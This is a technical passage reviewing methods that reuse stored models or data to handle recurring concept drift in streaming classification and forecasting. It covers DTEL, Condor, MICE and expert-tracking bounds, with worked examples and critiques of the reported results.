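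The main drawback of TIX is that the number of inputs grows with every stored model, without limit. After 120 chunks of 200 examples, each example would have more than a hundred extra inputs, many of them nearly identical, which would make a tree more likely to split on one that fits by chance. If the stored models use the outputs of older ones, the operator also cannot delete an old model without breaking the newer models that depend on it.

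### DTEL: refitting stored trees

The method that Sun and colleagues propose, Diversity and Transfer based Ensemble Learning (DTEL), changes copies of the old models. It stores up to 25 decision trees, each trained on a single chunk. When a new labelled chunk arrives, DTEL does the following:

1. It trains a new tree on the chunk.
2. It copies each stored tree, sends the new examples down the copy, and resets the label of each leaf to match the examples that reach it.
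3. Where a leaf still needs splitting, it grows a subtree from the new examples in that leaf.
4. The adapted copies and the new tree vote on later examples, with AUE2's weights.
5. It adds the new tree to the pool, deletes one tree if the pool is full, and discards the adapted copies when the next chunk arrives.

Relabelling keeps a tree's splits and replaces only the labels of its leaves. When the property news reader's interests change, swapping these labels is enough to adapt a tree that already separates articles on houses from articles on holiday homes.

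The threshold data are less favourable for DTEL. A tree that learned θ = 10 might have a leaf for all points where x1 and x2 are both at most 5, which were all positive. At θ = 7, 18% of that box is negative, and relabelling the leaf cannot separate the two classes, so DTEL has to grow a subtree there. The tree's splits along the old line at 10 are now useless, but they do no harm if enough new examples reach each leaf to label it correctly. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a leaf that receives one example gets the wrong label 10% of the time, while a majority of three examples is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A large old tree is therefore hard to relabel from a small chunk, because few examples reach each leaf.

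Sun and colleagues use voting weights to limit the influence of badly adapted trees, but the weights differ too little to do this well. DTEL measures each adapted tree's error on the same chunk the tree was just fitted to, so nearly all the errors are small. With two equally common classes, the new tree has a weight of 4, while an adapted tree with a mean squared error of 0.03 has a weight of 3.6 and one with 0.08 has a weight of 3.0. The vote is therefore close to a simple majority among up to 26 trees, even if some would do much worse on fresh examples.

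### Choosing which trees to keep

An adapted tree fits the newest chunk, so DTEL stores only the originals, which differ more from each other. Sun and colleagues argue that nobody knows which old tree will adapt well to a future concept, so the pool should be varied instead of accurate on the current data. DTEL measures variety with Yule's Q statistic, described earlier for online ensembles, which it computes from the right and wrong answers of the stored trees on the newest chunk:

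diversity = 1 − average Q over all pairs of trees

When the pool is full, DTEL temporarily adds the new tree, then deletes the tree whose removal leaves the pool most diverse. For example, if the pool had room for two trees, DTEL might use ten examples to choose which two of three to keep.

| Tree | Examples 1–4 | 5–7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 8 |
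| B | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
| C | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 6 |

| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Q | Diversity if this pair stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 1 | 1 and 1 | (7×1 − 1×1)/(7×1 + 1×1) = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 5 | 1 | 3 and 1 | (5×1 − 3×1)/(5×1 + 3×1) = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B and C | 4 | 0 | 4 and 2 | (4×0 − 4×2)/(4×0 + 4×2) = −1 | 2 |

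DTEL deletes tree A, although it is one of the two most accurate. A rule based on accuracy would have deleted C.

This rule removes duplicates, which is useful after a long stable period. Ten trees trained on the same concept make mostly the same errors, so Q is close to 1 for each pair. In AUE2, such trees can outvote the one model that fits a returning concept.

However, Q can also make models of two different concepts look like duplicates. Suppose the stream is at θ = 7. The model for 10 is wrong between the lines at 7 and 10, and the model for 13 is wrong between the lines at 7 and 13. The model for 13 is therefore wrong wherever the model for 10 is, which makes Q exactly 1. DTEL would measure no diversity in this pair, even though the two models disagree on a quarter of the square. Q is also undefined when one tree makes no errors on the chunk, because the formula becomes 0/0. This can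 easily happen with the new tree, which has just trained on that chunk, so an implementation needs a rule for it.

### How DTEL performed

The 2017 preprint compared DTEL with SEA, Learn++.NSE, AUE2 and TIX on 15 artificial and four real streams. The artificial streams covered five kinds of drift, each with three combinations of severity and chunk size. Each stream had 120 chunks of 200 or 500 examples, with 10% noise. SEA, AUE2 and DTEL could keep up to 25 models, or three on the click data. The table gives average accuracy on the artificial streams with severe drift and chunks of 200, followed by the real streams.

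| Stream | DTEL | SEA | Learn++.NSE | AUE2 | TIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold data (SEA200A) | 94.8% | 86.3% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 87.8% |
| Rotating points, six classes | 71.9% | 37.9% | 62.2% | 52.7% | 65.0% |
| Circle that changes size | 84.8% | 79.9% | 81.3% | 82.2% | 79.0% |
| Moving sine curve | 82.5% | 65.8% | 78.0% | 71.9% | 77.1% |
| Changing logical rules | 89.5% | 70.1% | 82.7% | 86.1% | 89.9% |
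| Forest cover | 91.8% | 71.5% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 88.3% |
| PokerHand | 51.2% | 56.4% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 47.2% |
| Electricity | 75.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% | 76.5% | 73.6% |
| Clicks (Tencent) | 82.0% | 66.1% | 77.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |

On the other ten artificial streams, DTEL ranged from 0.5 points behind the best rival to 7.7 points ahead. TIX matched or slightly beat DTEL on all three streams with logical rules, where an old rule's output is a convenient input for a new one. DTEL lost to SEA by 5 points on PokerHand, perhaps because the rules of poker never change, so old models don't become outdated. None of the differences on Electricity was statistically significant. In chunk-by-chunk tests, DTEL was significantly better than AUE2 on ten of the 19 streams, worse on one and not significantly different on eight.

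Two features of the set-up favoured DTEL. On the artificial streams, each method trained on one chunk and then predicted another from the same concept, so the results exclude the errors every method makes just after a drift. AUE2 also used Hoeffding trees, while the other methods used ordinary decision trees that can split freely on 200 examples. With six classes and the usual setting of one in ten million for δ, a Hoeffding tree splits after 200 examples only if the best attribute's information gain exceeds the second best's by 0.52. AUE2's poor result on the rotating points may therefore be due more to its slow-growing trees than to how it uses old models.

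The overall ranking is less certain than the preprint suggests. The preprint gives DTEL a mean rank across the 19 streams of 1.29 in its text and 1.34 in its table, but ranking the published average accuracies gives 1.39 for DTEL and 2.76 for AUE2. The table's ranks match these accuracies except on PokerHand, where they fit only if DTEL beat AUE2, although AUE2's published average is 0.1 points higher. The statistical test requires a gap of 1.40 in mean rank to show that DTEL is better than AUE2. The gap is 1.47 using the table's figures but 1.37 using the published accuracies. The 2018 journal version, in which Sun and colleagues used five real streams instead of four, also favours DTEL overall.

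DTEL was also the slowest method, because it adapts every stored tree to every chunk. On the threshold data in the table above, it took 266 seconds, compared with 5 for AUE2 and 21 to 32 for the others. Adapting the old trees took 243 of those seconds. On PokerHand, DTEL took three and a half hours, or about 13 seconds for each chunk of 1,000 examples. For an operator whose labels arrive once a day, 13 seconds hardly matters, and the trees can be adapted in parallel. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the size of the pool up to about 20 trees and then levelled off, so a pool smaller than that saves time but loses some accuracy.

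### A stream that alternates every half-day

On the click data, the weights fitted to one half-day may have been wrong for the next, which would help to explain why accuracy swung between nearly 100% and roughly 50%. Sun and colleagues did not test this. If working hours and leisure hours are different concepts, the newest labelled chunk always comes from the wrong one. DTEL then adds to the problem in one respect, because it relabels even yesterday evening's tree with this morning's labels before using it this evening.

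Weights from the wrong half-day do not explain everything, because they should lower accuracy in both halves, and in one half it was almost perfect. Perhaps nearly all the examples in that half have the same label, or the clicks in the other half are hard to predict from the 100 inputs. An operator could find out by training one model only on mornings and another only on afternoons. If accuracy in the weak half then rises well above 50%, the wrong weights were the cause, and keeping a separate ensemble for each half-day would be a simple fix.

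### Which part of DTEL helps?

The preprint tests DTEL only as a whole, so it does not show whether the gain comes from adapting the trees or from keeping a diverse pool. The gain could also come from averaging, with old knowledge contributing little. DTEL's 26 trees are all fitted to the current chunk but differ in structure, and Wang and colleagues found that averaging trees lowers error considerably.

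If the rotating points turn by the stated angle with each chunk, the slower version makes only one full turn in 120 chunks, so no orientation returns before the end. DTEL still led the best rival by 7.7 points on that version, compared with 6.8 on the faster one, which makes two full turns. Recalling earlier concepts is therefore unlikely to explain most of the lead, unless the six classes form a similar pattern at several angles within a turn.

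A fair test would compare DTEL with a version that keeps the latest 25 trees instead of the most diverse ones, and with a version that lets the stored trees vote without adapting them. It should also include 25 trees with randomly chosen splits, relabelled on each chunk in the same way. If the random trees did as well, the splits learned from earlier concepts would not have helped.

### Condor: pulling a new model towards old ones

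Condor takes a different route to the same goal. Zhao, Cai and Zhou (2018), in *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse*, use linear classifiers, in which each input has a coefficient and the sign of the weighted sum gives the label. Every 50 examples, or sooner if an ADWIN detector raises an alarm, Condor trains a new classifier on the latest examples. It chooses the coefficients w that minimise

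(1/m) Σ loss(w · xᵢ, yᵢ) + μ ‖w − w_p‖²

Here m is the number of new examples, and w_p = Σ β_j w_j is a weighted mix of the stored models' coefficients. The second term penalises distance from this mix, so the model moves away from it only as far as the new data justify.

Suppose a model has one coefficient and its input has a mean square of 1. The old mix sets the coefficient to 2, and the new examples alone would give 3. With squared loss, the solution is (3 + 2μ)/(1 + μ), where μ is the strength of the pull toward the old value. The solution is about 2.9 for μ = 0.1, 2.5 for μ = 1 and about 2.1 for μ = 10. A strong pull helps when there are few new examples and the old mix is good, but it does harm when the mix comes from the wrong concept.

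The system of equations that Zhao and colleagues give for computing the solution doesn't match this formula. The formula implies a term proportional to mμ, but the published system has 1/μ in its place, so a large μ would mean a weak pull. They used μ = 200 and read the good results at large values as evidence for reusing models. If they solved the published system, those results would instead be evidence that a weak pull works best. It is therefore worth trying both strong and weak pulls when implementing Condor.

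The weights β decide which old models enter the mix. They all start equal after each update. After every labelled example, Condor multiplies each model's weight by

exp(−η × loss)

with η = 0.75, so a full error (a loss of 1) cuts the weight to 47%. Dynamic Weighted Majority uses nearly the same factor. Over 50 examples, a model that errs on 25.5% more of them than the best one ends up with less than a ten-thousandth of the best one's weight. If the difference is only 5 points, it keeps about 15%. The same weights decide the models' votes on new examples. Because Condor makes the weights equal again after each update, a model that was useless for a while can regain its influence immediately.

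Zhao and colleagues show this on a stream of 1,500 e-mails in which a simulated user alternates between two sets of interests every 300 messages. In the last period, the models from the first and third periods, when the user had the same interests, each quickly reached a weight of 0.5, while the other two fell to almost zero. A similar test also worked on data whose threshold alternated between 10 and 20, but at 20 every possible input is positive, so the two concepts were very easy to tell apart.

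### What Condor's guarantee assumes

Zhao and colleagues prove that the gap between a new model's true error and its error on m training examples shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, or as fast as 1/m if the mix of old models has almost no error on the current concept. With 50 examples and ignoring constants, these rates give gaps of about 14 and 2 percentage points.

The result requires all m examples to be independent draws from one concept, so a drift within the 50 examples breaks the guarantee. The loss must also be bounded and must not change abruptly with the prediction. The theorem in the journal version, *Handling concept drift via model reuse* (Zhao, Cai and Zhou, 2019), also assumes that the mix of old models is given in advance. Condor chooses the mix with the same examples it then trains on, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, although choosing among at most 25 models is unlikely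 to distort the result much.

The guarantee covers only the gap between training error and true error. If the new model is pulled so strongly toward a bad mix of old models that it copies the mix, both errors are high even though the gap is small. The result is useful only when the mix already fits the current concept.

A second result limits how much worse the weighted vote can do than the best single stored model. With 25 models and 50 examples, the vote's total loss is at most 9 higher, where the loss on each example is at most 1. That allows up to 18 extra errors per 100 predictions. If one stored model fits perfectly, the limit falls to 3.2, but only if the step size η is set for that case, and nobody knows in advance whether it will hold. A third result covers a drifting stream as a whole. In it, the best interval between updates is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of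 the speed of drift, as is the best length of a sliding window.

### What Condor's tests show

Zhao and colleagues tested Condor on 12 artificial and ten real streams, with 25 stored models, and measured its accuracy on new data before training on that data. They report that it came first on 16 of the 22 streams. In the journal version they added a competing method, HybridForest, which beat Condor on two real streams by 5 percentage points each. By the accuracies in that version, Condor came first on 12 streams. It was 16 points behind Learn++.NSE on the circle stream and 14 behind on the sine curve stream, because a linear classifier cannot follow a curved boundary. After Zhao and colleagues transformed the inputs to allow curved boundaries, its accuracy on the circle stream rose from 68.4% to 85.1%.

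The journal version also has the test that DTEL lacks, which is a comparison with Condor without the pull towards old models.

| Stream | Condor without the pull | Condor |
|---|---|---|
| News messages, first set | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| News messages, second set | 68.2% | 75.1% |
| Spam | 90.4% | 95.2% |
| E-mail list with alternating interests | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| Rain or no rain | 69.1% | 79.4% |
| Gas sensors, six classes | 59.2% | 81.6% |
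| Power supply, morning or afternoon | 49.9% | 72.8% |
| Electricity price, up or down | 63.3% | 84.7% |

The gains are large on four of the eight streams, but they don't come from recalling concepts that returned after a long absence. The e-mail list is the only stream in the table whose interests are known to alternate, and it gained nothing, presumably because the voting weights had already brought back the right models. Condor keeps the latest 25 models and updates every 50 examples, so its pool reaches back at most 1,250 examples, or 26 days of half-hourly prices in the electricity data. Knowledge from earlier examples can survive only indirectly, through models that Condor pulled towards it.

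A simpler explanation is that 50 examples were too few to learn from. Without the pull towards earlier models, Condor did no better than always predicting "no rain" on the rain data, and no better than chance on the power data. The pull lets each model benefit from more past data, as a longer window would. The comparison doesn't include a linear classifier trained on the last 1,250 examples, so it cannot show whether reusing models works better than keeping more data. The electricity result is also slightly below the 85.3% that the no-change predictor reached in Verma and colleagues' tests.

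On two streams with recurring interests, Zhao and colleagues compared Condor with methods built for recurring drift. On the e-mail list, Condor's accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 77.5% for the best of those methods and 86.2% for both TIX and DTEL. On spam, Condor led by only half a point, 95.4% to 94.9%. The figures for the specialised methods come from earlier publications, and Condor's result on the e-mail list is 4 points higher here than in the main comparison, so small differences mean little.

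### DTEL in a second test

The same experiments retested DTEL, which scored 80.5% on SEA200A, compared with 94.8% in its original preprint. Some of this gap probably comes from how the tests were scored. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier scores only 90%, so the original test must have used mostly clean labels. If the retest used noisy labels, DTEL's 80.5% corresponds to about 88% on clean labels and Condor's 86.4% to 95.5%, roughly level with DTEL's original result.

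The remaining 7 points may come from using chunks of 50 examples instead of 200 and from including the errors just after each drift. Relabelling the leaves of 25 old trees is much harder with 50 noisy examples than with 200. Smaller chunks would also explain why DTEL was more accurate than Learn++.NSE on 18 of 19 streams in its original test but less accurate on 16 of 22 in the retest. Operators considering DTEL should therefore test it with the chunk size their application provides.

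### Copying a forecaster when the data shift

*Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler form of adaptation to forecast time series, where the target is a number instead of a label. It stores several neural forecasters, each with a running mean and standard deviation of the data it has handled. For each new stretch of data, the system selects the forecaster whose statistics are closest. If the mean of the new data differs from that forecaster's mean by more than three of its standard deviations, the system copies the forecaster and trains the copy on the new data at a higher learning rate. The original stays unchanged until its own kind of data returns. The system deletes forecasters that stay idle for too long.

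The researchers added this pool to seven kinds of network on eight datasets. It lowered the squared error in 47 of the 56 combinations, by 3.5% on average. The largest reduction, 24%, was on exchange rates, for the network that had the highest error there without a pool. Its error was still 0.412, higher than that of five other networks without a pool, the best of which had an error of 0.295. The pool made no difference on road traffic, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to frequent small fluctuations without distinct concepts.

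The method never uses forecasting errors to decide when to make a copy. It therefore creates a new forecaster when the general level of a series shifts, but not when only the hour-to-hour pattern changes. The selected forecaster then keeps training on the new pattern and gradually loses the old one.

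## Deciding whether old knowledge is worth reusing

Keeping old models or data is worthwhile only if relearning a returning concept would be slow. A stored copy barely helps a classifier that can learn the concept from 50 labelled examples, even if the concept returns every week, but it can prevent many errors at each return if the classifier needs 1,000. The recognition methods and adapted trees described so far all add overhead and sometimes bring back the wrong knowledge, so an operator should first estimate how many errors reuse would prevent.

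Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this saving in *Recall or Relearn?* and test it with a method called MICE (Mixture of In-Context Experts). MICE uses the tabular foundation model TabPFN with a context of at most 1,000 labelled rows. It stores rows from each past concept instead of a trained model, and recalls a concept by putting those rows back into the context. An expert is TabPFN with one particular context. Rows arrive in batches of 100, and the labels for each batch arrive before TabPFN has to predict the next.

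### What one return saves

Suppose a concept returns and stays for J batches. One learner recalls the stored rows, while another starts with an empty context and relearns from new labels. The first learner's lead in average accuracy is

gain = (1/J) Σ max(0, A − a_j), summed over j = 1, …, J − 1

where A is the accuracy with the stored rows and a_j is the accuracy of relearning after j labelled batches. On a plot of accuracy against labelled rows, the sum is the area between the level line at A and the learning curve. Dividing by J spreads that area over the whole stay.

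For illustration, let A be 95% and let relearning pass through 60%, 75%, 85% and 90% before it draws level.

| Batch of the stay | Labelled rows so far | Accuracy of relearning | Accuracy with stored rows | Errors saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 60% | 95% | 35 |
| 3 | 200 | 75% | 95% | 20 |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 95% | 10 |
| 5 | 400 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 6 and later | 500 or more | 95% | 95% | 0 |

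Reusing a stored model avoids 70 errors each time an old concept returns. This raises accuracy over that period by 14 percentage points if the concept lasts 500 rows, but by only 3.5 points if it lasts 2,000.

The formula leaves out the first batch after a concept returns. Wu and colleagues prove only that this batch changes the gain by at most 1/J in either direction. If the concept stays for five batches, this limit is 20 percentage points, which is more than the gain itself. The actual effect should be much smaller, because neither learner has a label from the returned concept when it predicts that batch.

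The formula also rests on two assumptions. The stored rows must all come from the returning concept, and the better expert must lead clearly on every labelled batch. The second assumption matters because MICE sets each expert's weight from its latest batch alone:

weight ∝ exp(−10 × log-loss)

Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that an expert gave to the correct label, averaged over the batch. If a stored expert has a log-loss of 0.2 and the recent-window expert has 0.8, the stored expert gets about 400 times the weight. Stale members therefore cannot outvote it, although they can in AUE2. If two experts' log-losses differ by only 0.01, the better one gets 52% of the weight.

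With K experts, the proof holds only if (K − 1) exp(−10g) is smaller than the gap between the leader's two highest class probabilities, where g is the leader's advantage in log-loss. MICE can hold 15 experts, so g must exceed 0.26 even when the leader is completely certain. On artificial streams, the leader had practically all the weight from the second batch of a returning concept. On real streams, its median advantage was about 0.01, far too small for the proof to apply strictly.

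### Hard concepts and easy ones

Wu and colleagues tested the formula on artificial streams with ten inputs and four classes, in which a cycle of three concepts repeated three times. The inputs formed 5, 30 or 100 clusters, and the concepts differed only in which class they assigned to each cluster. The network learned a concept from 50 rows when there were 5 clusters, but needed more than 1,000 when there were 100.

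The researchers measured these learning curves in advance and used them to predict how much recall would outperform a reset at each drift alarm. In the hardest of six settings, with 100 clusters and stays of 500 rows, they predicted a gain of 10.4 points, and MICE without its safeguard (explained below) gained 8.6. The prediction assumed 1,000 stored rows at every return, but only 500 exist after one such stay. Correcting this lowers the prediction to 9.2 points. These figures are averages over all three rounds, and recall cannot help in the first, so the gain at an actual return was about one and a half times as large.

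The rank correlation between predicted and observed gains was 0.94 across the six settings, and 0.83 for the full method on fresh streams. Six settings is a small sample, but a separate test with known boundaries supports the formula more directly, as the measured area was within 0.7 points of the predicted area in every setting.

Reusing old knowledge barely helped on 30 streams from six standard generators, including the threshold data, because TabPFN learns those concepts from about 200 rows, or two batches. The predicted gain was at most 0.4 points, and the observed gain was 0.1.

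ECPF beat an Adaptive Random Forest by 12 points on artificial loan decisions, which are also among these standard streams. Hoeffding trees learn slowly, so reusing old models could save ECPF more relearning than it could save MICE. The value of old knowledge depends on the learner as well as the concept, and it is lower when the learner is faster.

The table gives average accuracy on the three groups of streams. All the methods in the lower half use TabPFN.

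| Method | 24 cluster streams | 30 standard streams | 29 real streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest | 67.7% | 88.0% | 73.4% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 69.5% | 86.4% | 76.6% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 62.0% | 85.9% | 72.4% |
| Learn++.NSE | 61.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% |
| Latest 1,000 rows | 61.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Reset at each alarm | 84.1% | 94.8% | 81.5% |
| Mix of three recent windows | 81.6% | 94.6% | 83.0% |
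| MICE without the safeguard | 86.8% | 95.3% | 83.3% |
| MICE | 86.4% | 95.0% | 83.8% |

On the cluster streams, MICE beat the plain window by 24.5 points, but a reset alone gained 22.2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from dropping rows of the wrong concept, which needs no memory of the past. The 1,000-row window does badly because each concept lasts 500 rows, so the window always holds rows from at least two concepts.

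The older ensembles did poorly on the real streams. The best of the four was 6.7 points behind the plain window, and Learn++.NSE came last. These ensembles ran with ten members and default settings, and a forest of 100 trees would probably have done better. The gap was smaller on easier data. On nine other segments of Bitcoin transactions and network traffic, Streaming Random Patches matched the plain window at 98.57%, and MICE scored 98.59%. The comparison includes no method that recalls trained models from a pool, such as ECPF or SELeCT, so it does not show whether such methods could close the gap.

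### When the stored rows come from two concepts

Reusing stored rows can hurt a classifier if the cuts between concepts are badly placed. Wu and colleagues showed this with a simple version of MICE that closes and stores a segment every 500 rows. On eight cluster streams whose concepts changed exactly at the cuts, reusing stored rows gained 3.09 points over a reset. They then added 200 rows to the start of each stream, so that every change fell 200 rows into a segment, and the gain became a loss of 3.67 points. When they also moved the cuts by 200 rows, the gain returned to 3.01 points, so nearly all the damage came from the position of the cuts.

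In the streams with 500-row stays, each shifted segment held 300 rows of one concept and 200 of another. This mixture would be harmless with unlimited data and noise-free labels, because Wu and colleagues prove that a context then recalls whichever concept supplies more than half of its rows. But real segments are small. If a segment has five rows from a cluster, and each has a 60% chance of coming from the majority concept, the other concept supplies most of the five in 32% of cases.

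The full version of MICE looks for the boundaries. It tracks the error rate of a window of 300 rows and compares the latest one to three batches with up to five batches before them. It declares a change if the error rate has risen by more than

τ = √( ½ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ln(1/0.001) )

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of earlier and later rows. With 500 earlier rows, the limit is 20 points for one new batch and 14 points for three. In the threshold example, the drop from θ = 10 to θ = 7 raises the error by 25.5 points, so one batch is enough. A drop to 9 raises it by 9.5 points and would usually pass unnoticed. MICE also stores no segment shorter than 300 rows, so a concept that always leaves sooner never gets a stored context of its own.

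On 72 new cluster streams with changes at random positions, this version beat a reset on 70, by 2.85 points on average. When each concept lasted 500 rows, the gain was 5.17 points, compared with 0.66 when segments were cut at fixed intervals. The detector caught 570 of 576 changes, and 88% of the stored segments had at least 95% of their rows from one concept. The changes in these streams were sudden, and gradual drift would leave more mixed segments even with a perfect detector.

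When a segment closes, MICE decides whether it belongs to a concept it has already stored. The network classifies the segment's rows using each stored context in turn. As a baseline, it also classifies each half of the segment using the other half. If the error with the best stored context is at most 2 points above this baseline, MICE merges the segment with that context. It would merge the concepts for θ = 10 and θ = 9.8, but not those for 10 and 9.5. Each stored context keeps its latest 1,000 rows. The pool holds 12 contexts, and when it is full, MICE drops the one that has gone unused the longest.

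Merging mainly saves computation. A pool that kept every segment separately had 14.2 experts per batch, compared with 8.4 for MICE. With fixed cuts, MICE was 0.3 points more accurate than that pool on the cluster streams, short of the researchers' 0.5-point target, and about as accurate on real streams.

Reusing old data can reduce error, although repeated reuse makes contamination worse. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, study the simplest version of the problem, in which a learner tracks an average that jumps between M values. Over T noisy observations with S jumps, a learner that starts over after each jump has a total error of order σ√(ST), where σ measures the noise. A learner that reuses all earlier data from the same value has an error of order σ√(MT). With 10,000 observations, 100 jumps and 4 values, the errors are 1,000σ and 200σ, ignoring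 constant factors.

The lower figure is attainable only while the number of jumps stays below roughly √T, or 100 in this example. With more jumps, most of the errors occur before each jump can be detected, and Gafni and colleagues prove that no method can avoid them. More frequent returns therefore increase the value of stored data only up to roughly √T jumps.

Their algorithm also limits how often it uses each stored block of data. Each time a block contributes to an average over W observations, its counter rises by 1/W, and the algorithm stops using the block when the counter reaches a fixed budget. With a budget of 4, a block that always contributes to averages over 1,000 observations can be used 4,000 times. Without such a limit, a block with a few wrong observations adds the same bias every time it is used. In simulations, more reuse always lowered the error when the blocks were clean,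 but with contaminated blocks the error fell at first and then rose.

The algorithm also beat three other methods on readings from an electronic nose exposed to three concentrations of a chemical. One was a version of Condor, which periodically gives equal weights to all its stored models, including those of other concepts. Gafni and colleagues attribute its larger error to these equal weights. The researchers chose the order of the concentrations, so earlier ones were certain to return. MICE has no comparable limit on reuse, but each merged context keeps only its latest 1,000 rows, so new data gradually replace old mistakes.

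### The safeguard and its price

On real streams, where experts often score alike, weights based on a single batch can follow noise. Wu and colleagues therefore add a safeguard that mixes the prediction described so far with that of the plain window of the latest 1,000 rows. It measures both by the half Brier score, which is half the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). The score runs from 0 to 1. For each of the two predictors, the safeguard keeps a running total

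L_new = 0.9 × L_old + latest score

and sets the weight for the next batch in proportion to exp(−0.45 L_new). Older batches fade, so the total reflects about the last ten.

The safeguard reacts slowly by design. If recall beats the window by 0.3 on every batch, the gap between their totals levels off at 3, and recall gets at most 79% of the weight. The other 21% stays with the window. This is probably why the safeguard lowered accuracy on the cluster streams from 86.8% to 86.4%.

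In return, MICE has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data:

Σ 0.9^(T−t) × (score of MICE − score of window) ≤ 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39

The sum runs over all batches t up to the present one, T. The bound is loose. The factors 0.9^(T−t) add up to 10, so MICE could be worse than the window by 0.139 on every batch without breaking the bound. The window's average score on the real streams was 0.116, so the bound would allow MICE more than twice the window's loss. The bound also applies to the Brier score, not the number of errors. The measured results are more reassuring, as the sum never exceeded 0.15 on 33 development streams.

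Using log-loss as the safeguard's score lowered accuracy on one cluster stream from 86.4% to 74.9%. Log-loss penalizes a confident mistake so heavily that one bad batch after a change outweighed the next ten batches.

On the 29 real streams, MICE averaged 83.8% and the plain window 83.3%. MICE was ahead on 24 of them and never more than 0.23 points behind. Without the safeguard, it only matched the window's average and fell up to 2.3 points behind. The largest gain, 4.7 points, came on Rialto, a webcam stream with a daily cycle. Stored rows account for only part of the improvement. Removing them from a version with fixed cuts lowered the score by 0.35 points on average, so the rest came from mixing windows of different lengths.

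A longer window is a serious alternative to reusing old models. A plain window of 3,000 rows took 0.42 seconds per batch, against 1.07 for MICE with fixed cuts, and was more accurate on 21 of the 29 streams. MICE still led by 0.31 points on average because it won by 6.9 points on Rialto and by 3.3 to 5.5 on four streams of insect recordings. This implies that the longer window led by about 0.6 points on average across the other 24 streams. An operator can expect reuse to lower accuracy slightly on most streams and raise it a lot on a few, but can't tell from the average which kind of stream they have.

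### Finding the right expert among many

A system that reuses stored experts also makes errors while it identifies which one fits. The theory of prediction with expert advice gives an upper bound on the resulting extra loss. It compares an algorithm's total loss with that of always following the current best expert, when the best of n experts changes k times over T rounds.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proved a limit of order k ln n + k ln(T/k) for an algorithm without memory of past experts. In its usual form, Fixed Share, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss) after every round, where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then spreads a small fraction α of the total weight evenly across the n experts, so no weight falls below α/n.

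Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, instead distribute that fraction, α, according to the experts' weights in earlier rounds. An expert that did well in the past therefore keeps a higher weight while it performs poorly. With 1,000 experts and α = 0.01, an expert that has been wrong for a long time has a weight of 0.00001 under Fixed Share. Under their method, if that expert held nearly all the weight in a third of the earlier rounds and α is spread evenly over all earlier rounds, its weight is about 0.0033. When it becomes the best expert again and beats the leader by 0.5 in log-loss per round, its weight matches the leader's after about 11 rounds instead of 23.

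Memory might help because identifying the best expert after each switch takes less information when the same few experts recur. Naming one of n experts at each of k switches takes k ln n nats. If only m different experts are ever best, naming those m once and then choosing among them at each switch takes about m ln n + k ln m nats. With n = 1,000, m = 3 and k = 20, the totals are 138 and 43 nats.

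These two figures leave out the regret from having to discover when the switches happen. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) compares the full bounds, which include it. The table gives their values for T = 2,000, which means each expert is best for about 95 rounds at a time.

| Method | Naming experts | Timing of switches and other terms | Total |
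|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Share, no memory | 145.1 | 112.1 | 257.2 |
| Bousquet and Warmuth | 34.6 | 247.2 | 281.8 |
| Robinson and Herbster | 33.2 | 214.9 | 248.1 |
| Best possible by counting | 40.5 | 115.1 | 155.6 |

The totals are upper limits on extra log-loss. They are half as large for squared loss and do not apply directly to the number of errors. The total for Bousquet and Warmuth's method counts the timing of each switch twice, which cancels the method's advantage in this example. The method in the last row would have to track every possible set of three experts, about 166 million of them.

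Subtracting Robinson and Herbster's bound from that of Fixed Share shows when memory gives the smaller limit:

n > e (m − 1)(T − 2) / (k − m + 1)

In this example the right-hand side is about 600, so a system with 1,000 experts benefits slightly and one with 25 stored models does not. For small pools, the theory therefore supports storing the models but not keeping a complicated record of when each one did well. MICE fits this advice because it has at most 15 experts and recalculates their weights from every batch.

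Memory does help when there are very many experts. Bousquet and Warmuth tested 20,000 experts, ten of which were best in turn for 200 rounds each, over three cycles. In the first cycle, when every good expert was new, Fixed Share had slightly lower loss than the version with memory. In the second and third cycles, the version with memory was clearly better, even though each good expert had been out of use for 1,800 rounds.

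### A procedure for deciding

To estimate whether old models are worth reusing, an operator needs to measure how fast the deployed model learns, how long concepts last, and how often they return. Past labelled data is enough to measure all three.

The first step is to find the best simple method by replaying the data with several window lengths, including one three times longer than seems necessary, and with a reset at each alarm. If the model can learn from every label, that is worth testing too. *When to Retrain* reports that for a linear classifier updated after every example, no schedule of full retraining was meaningfully better than never retraining in 54 comparisons. When the classifier stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat alarms under sudden and gradual drift, and alarms did better only under recurring drift. Every retraining fitted a fresh model to recent data,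 so the study does not show how reusing an old model would have compared.

**2. Measuring the learning curve.** One can take a long period that appears stable, set its last part aside for testing, and train the model on random samples of 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 earlier examples, repeating each size a few times and recording the accuracy. Wu and colleagues drew three samples of each size from 3,000 rows and tested on another 1,000. It helps to measure several concepts, because one may be much harder than another. If accuracy is already level after the first batch, reusing models from a pool saves no training data. The measurement is worth repeating whenever the model changes, because a better network may have made reuse unnecessary.

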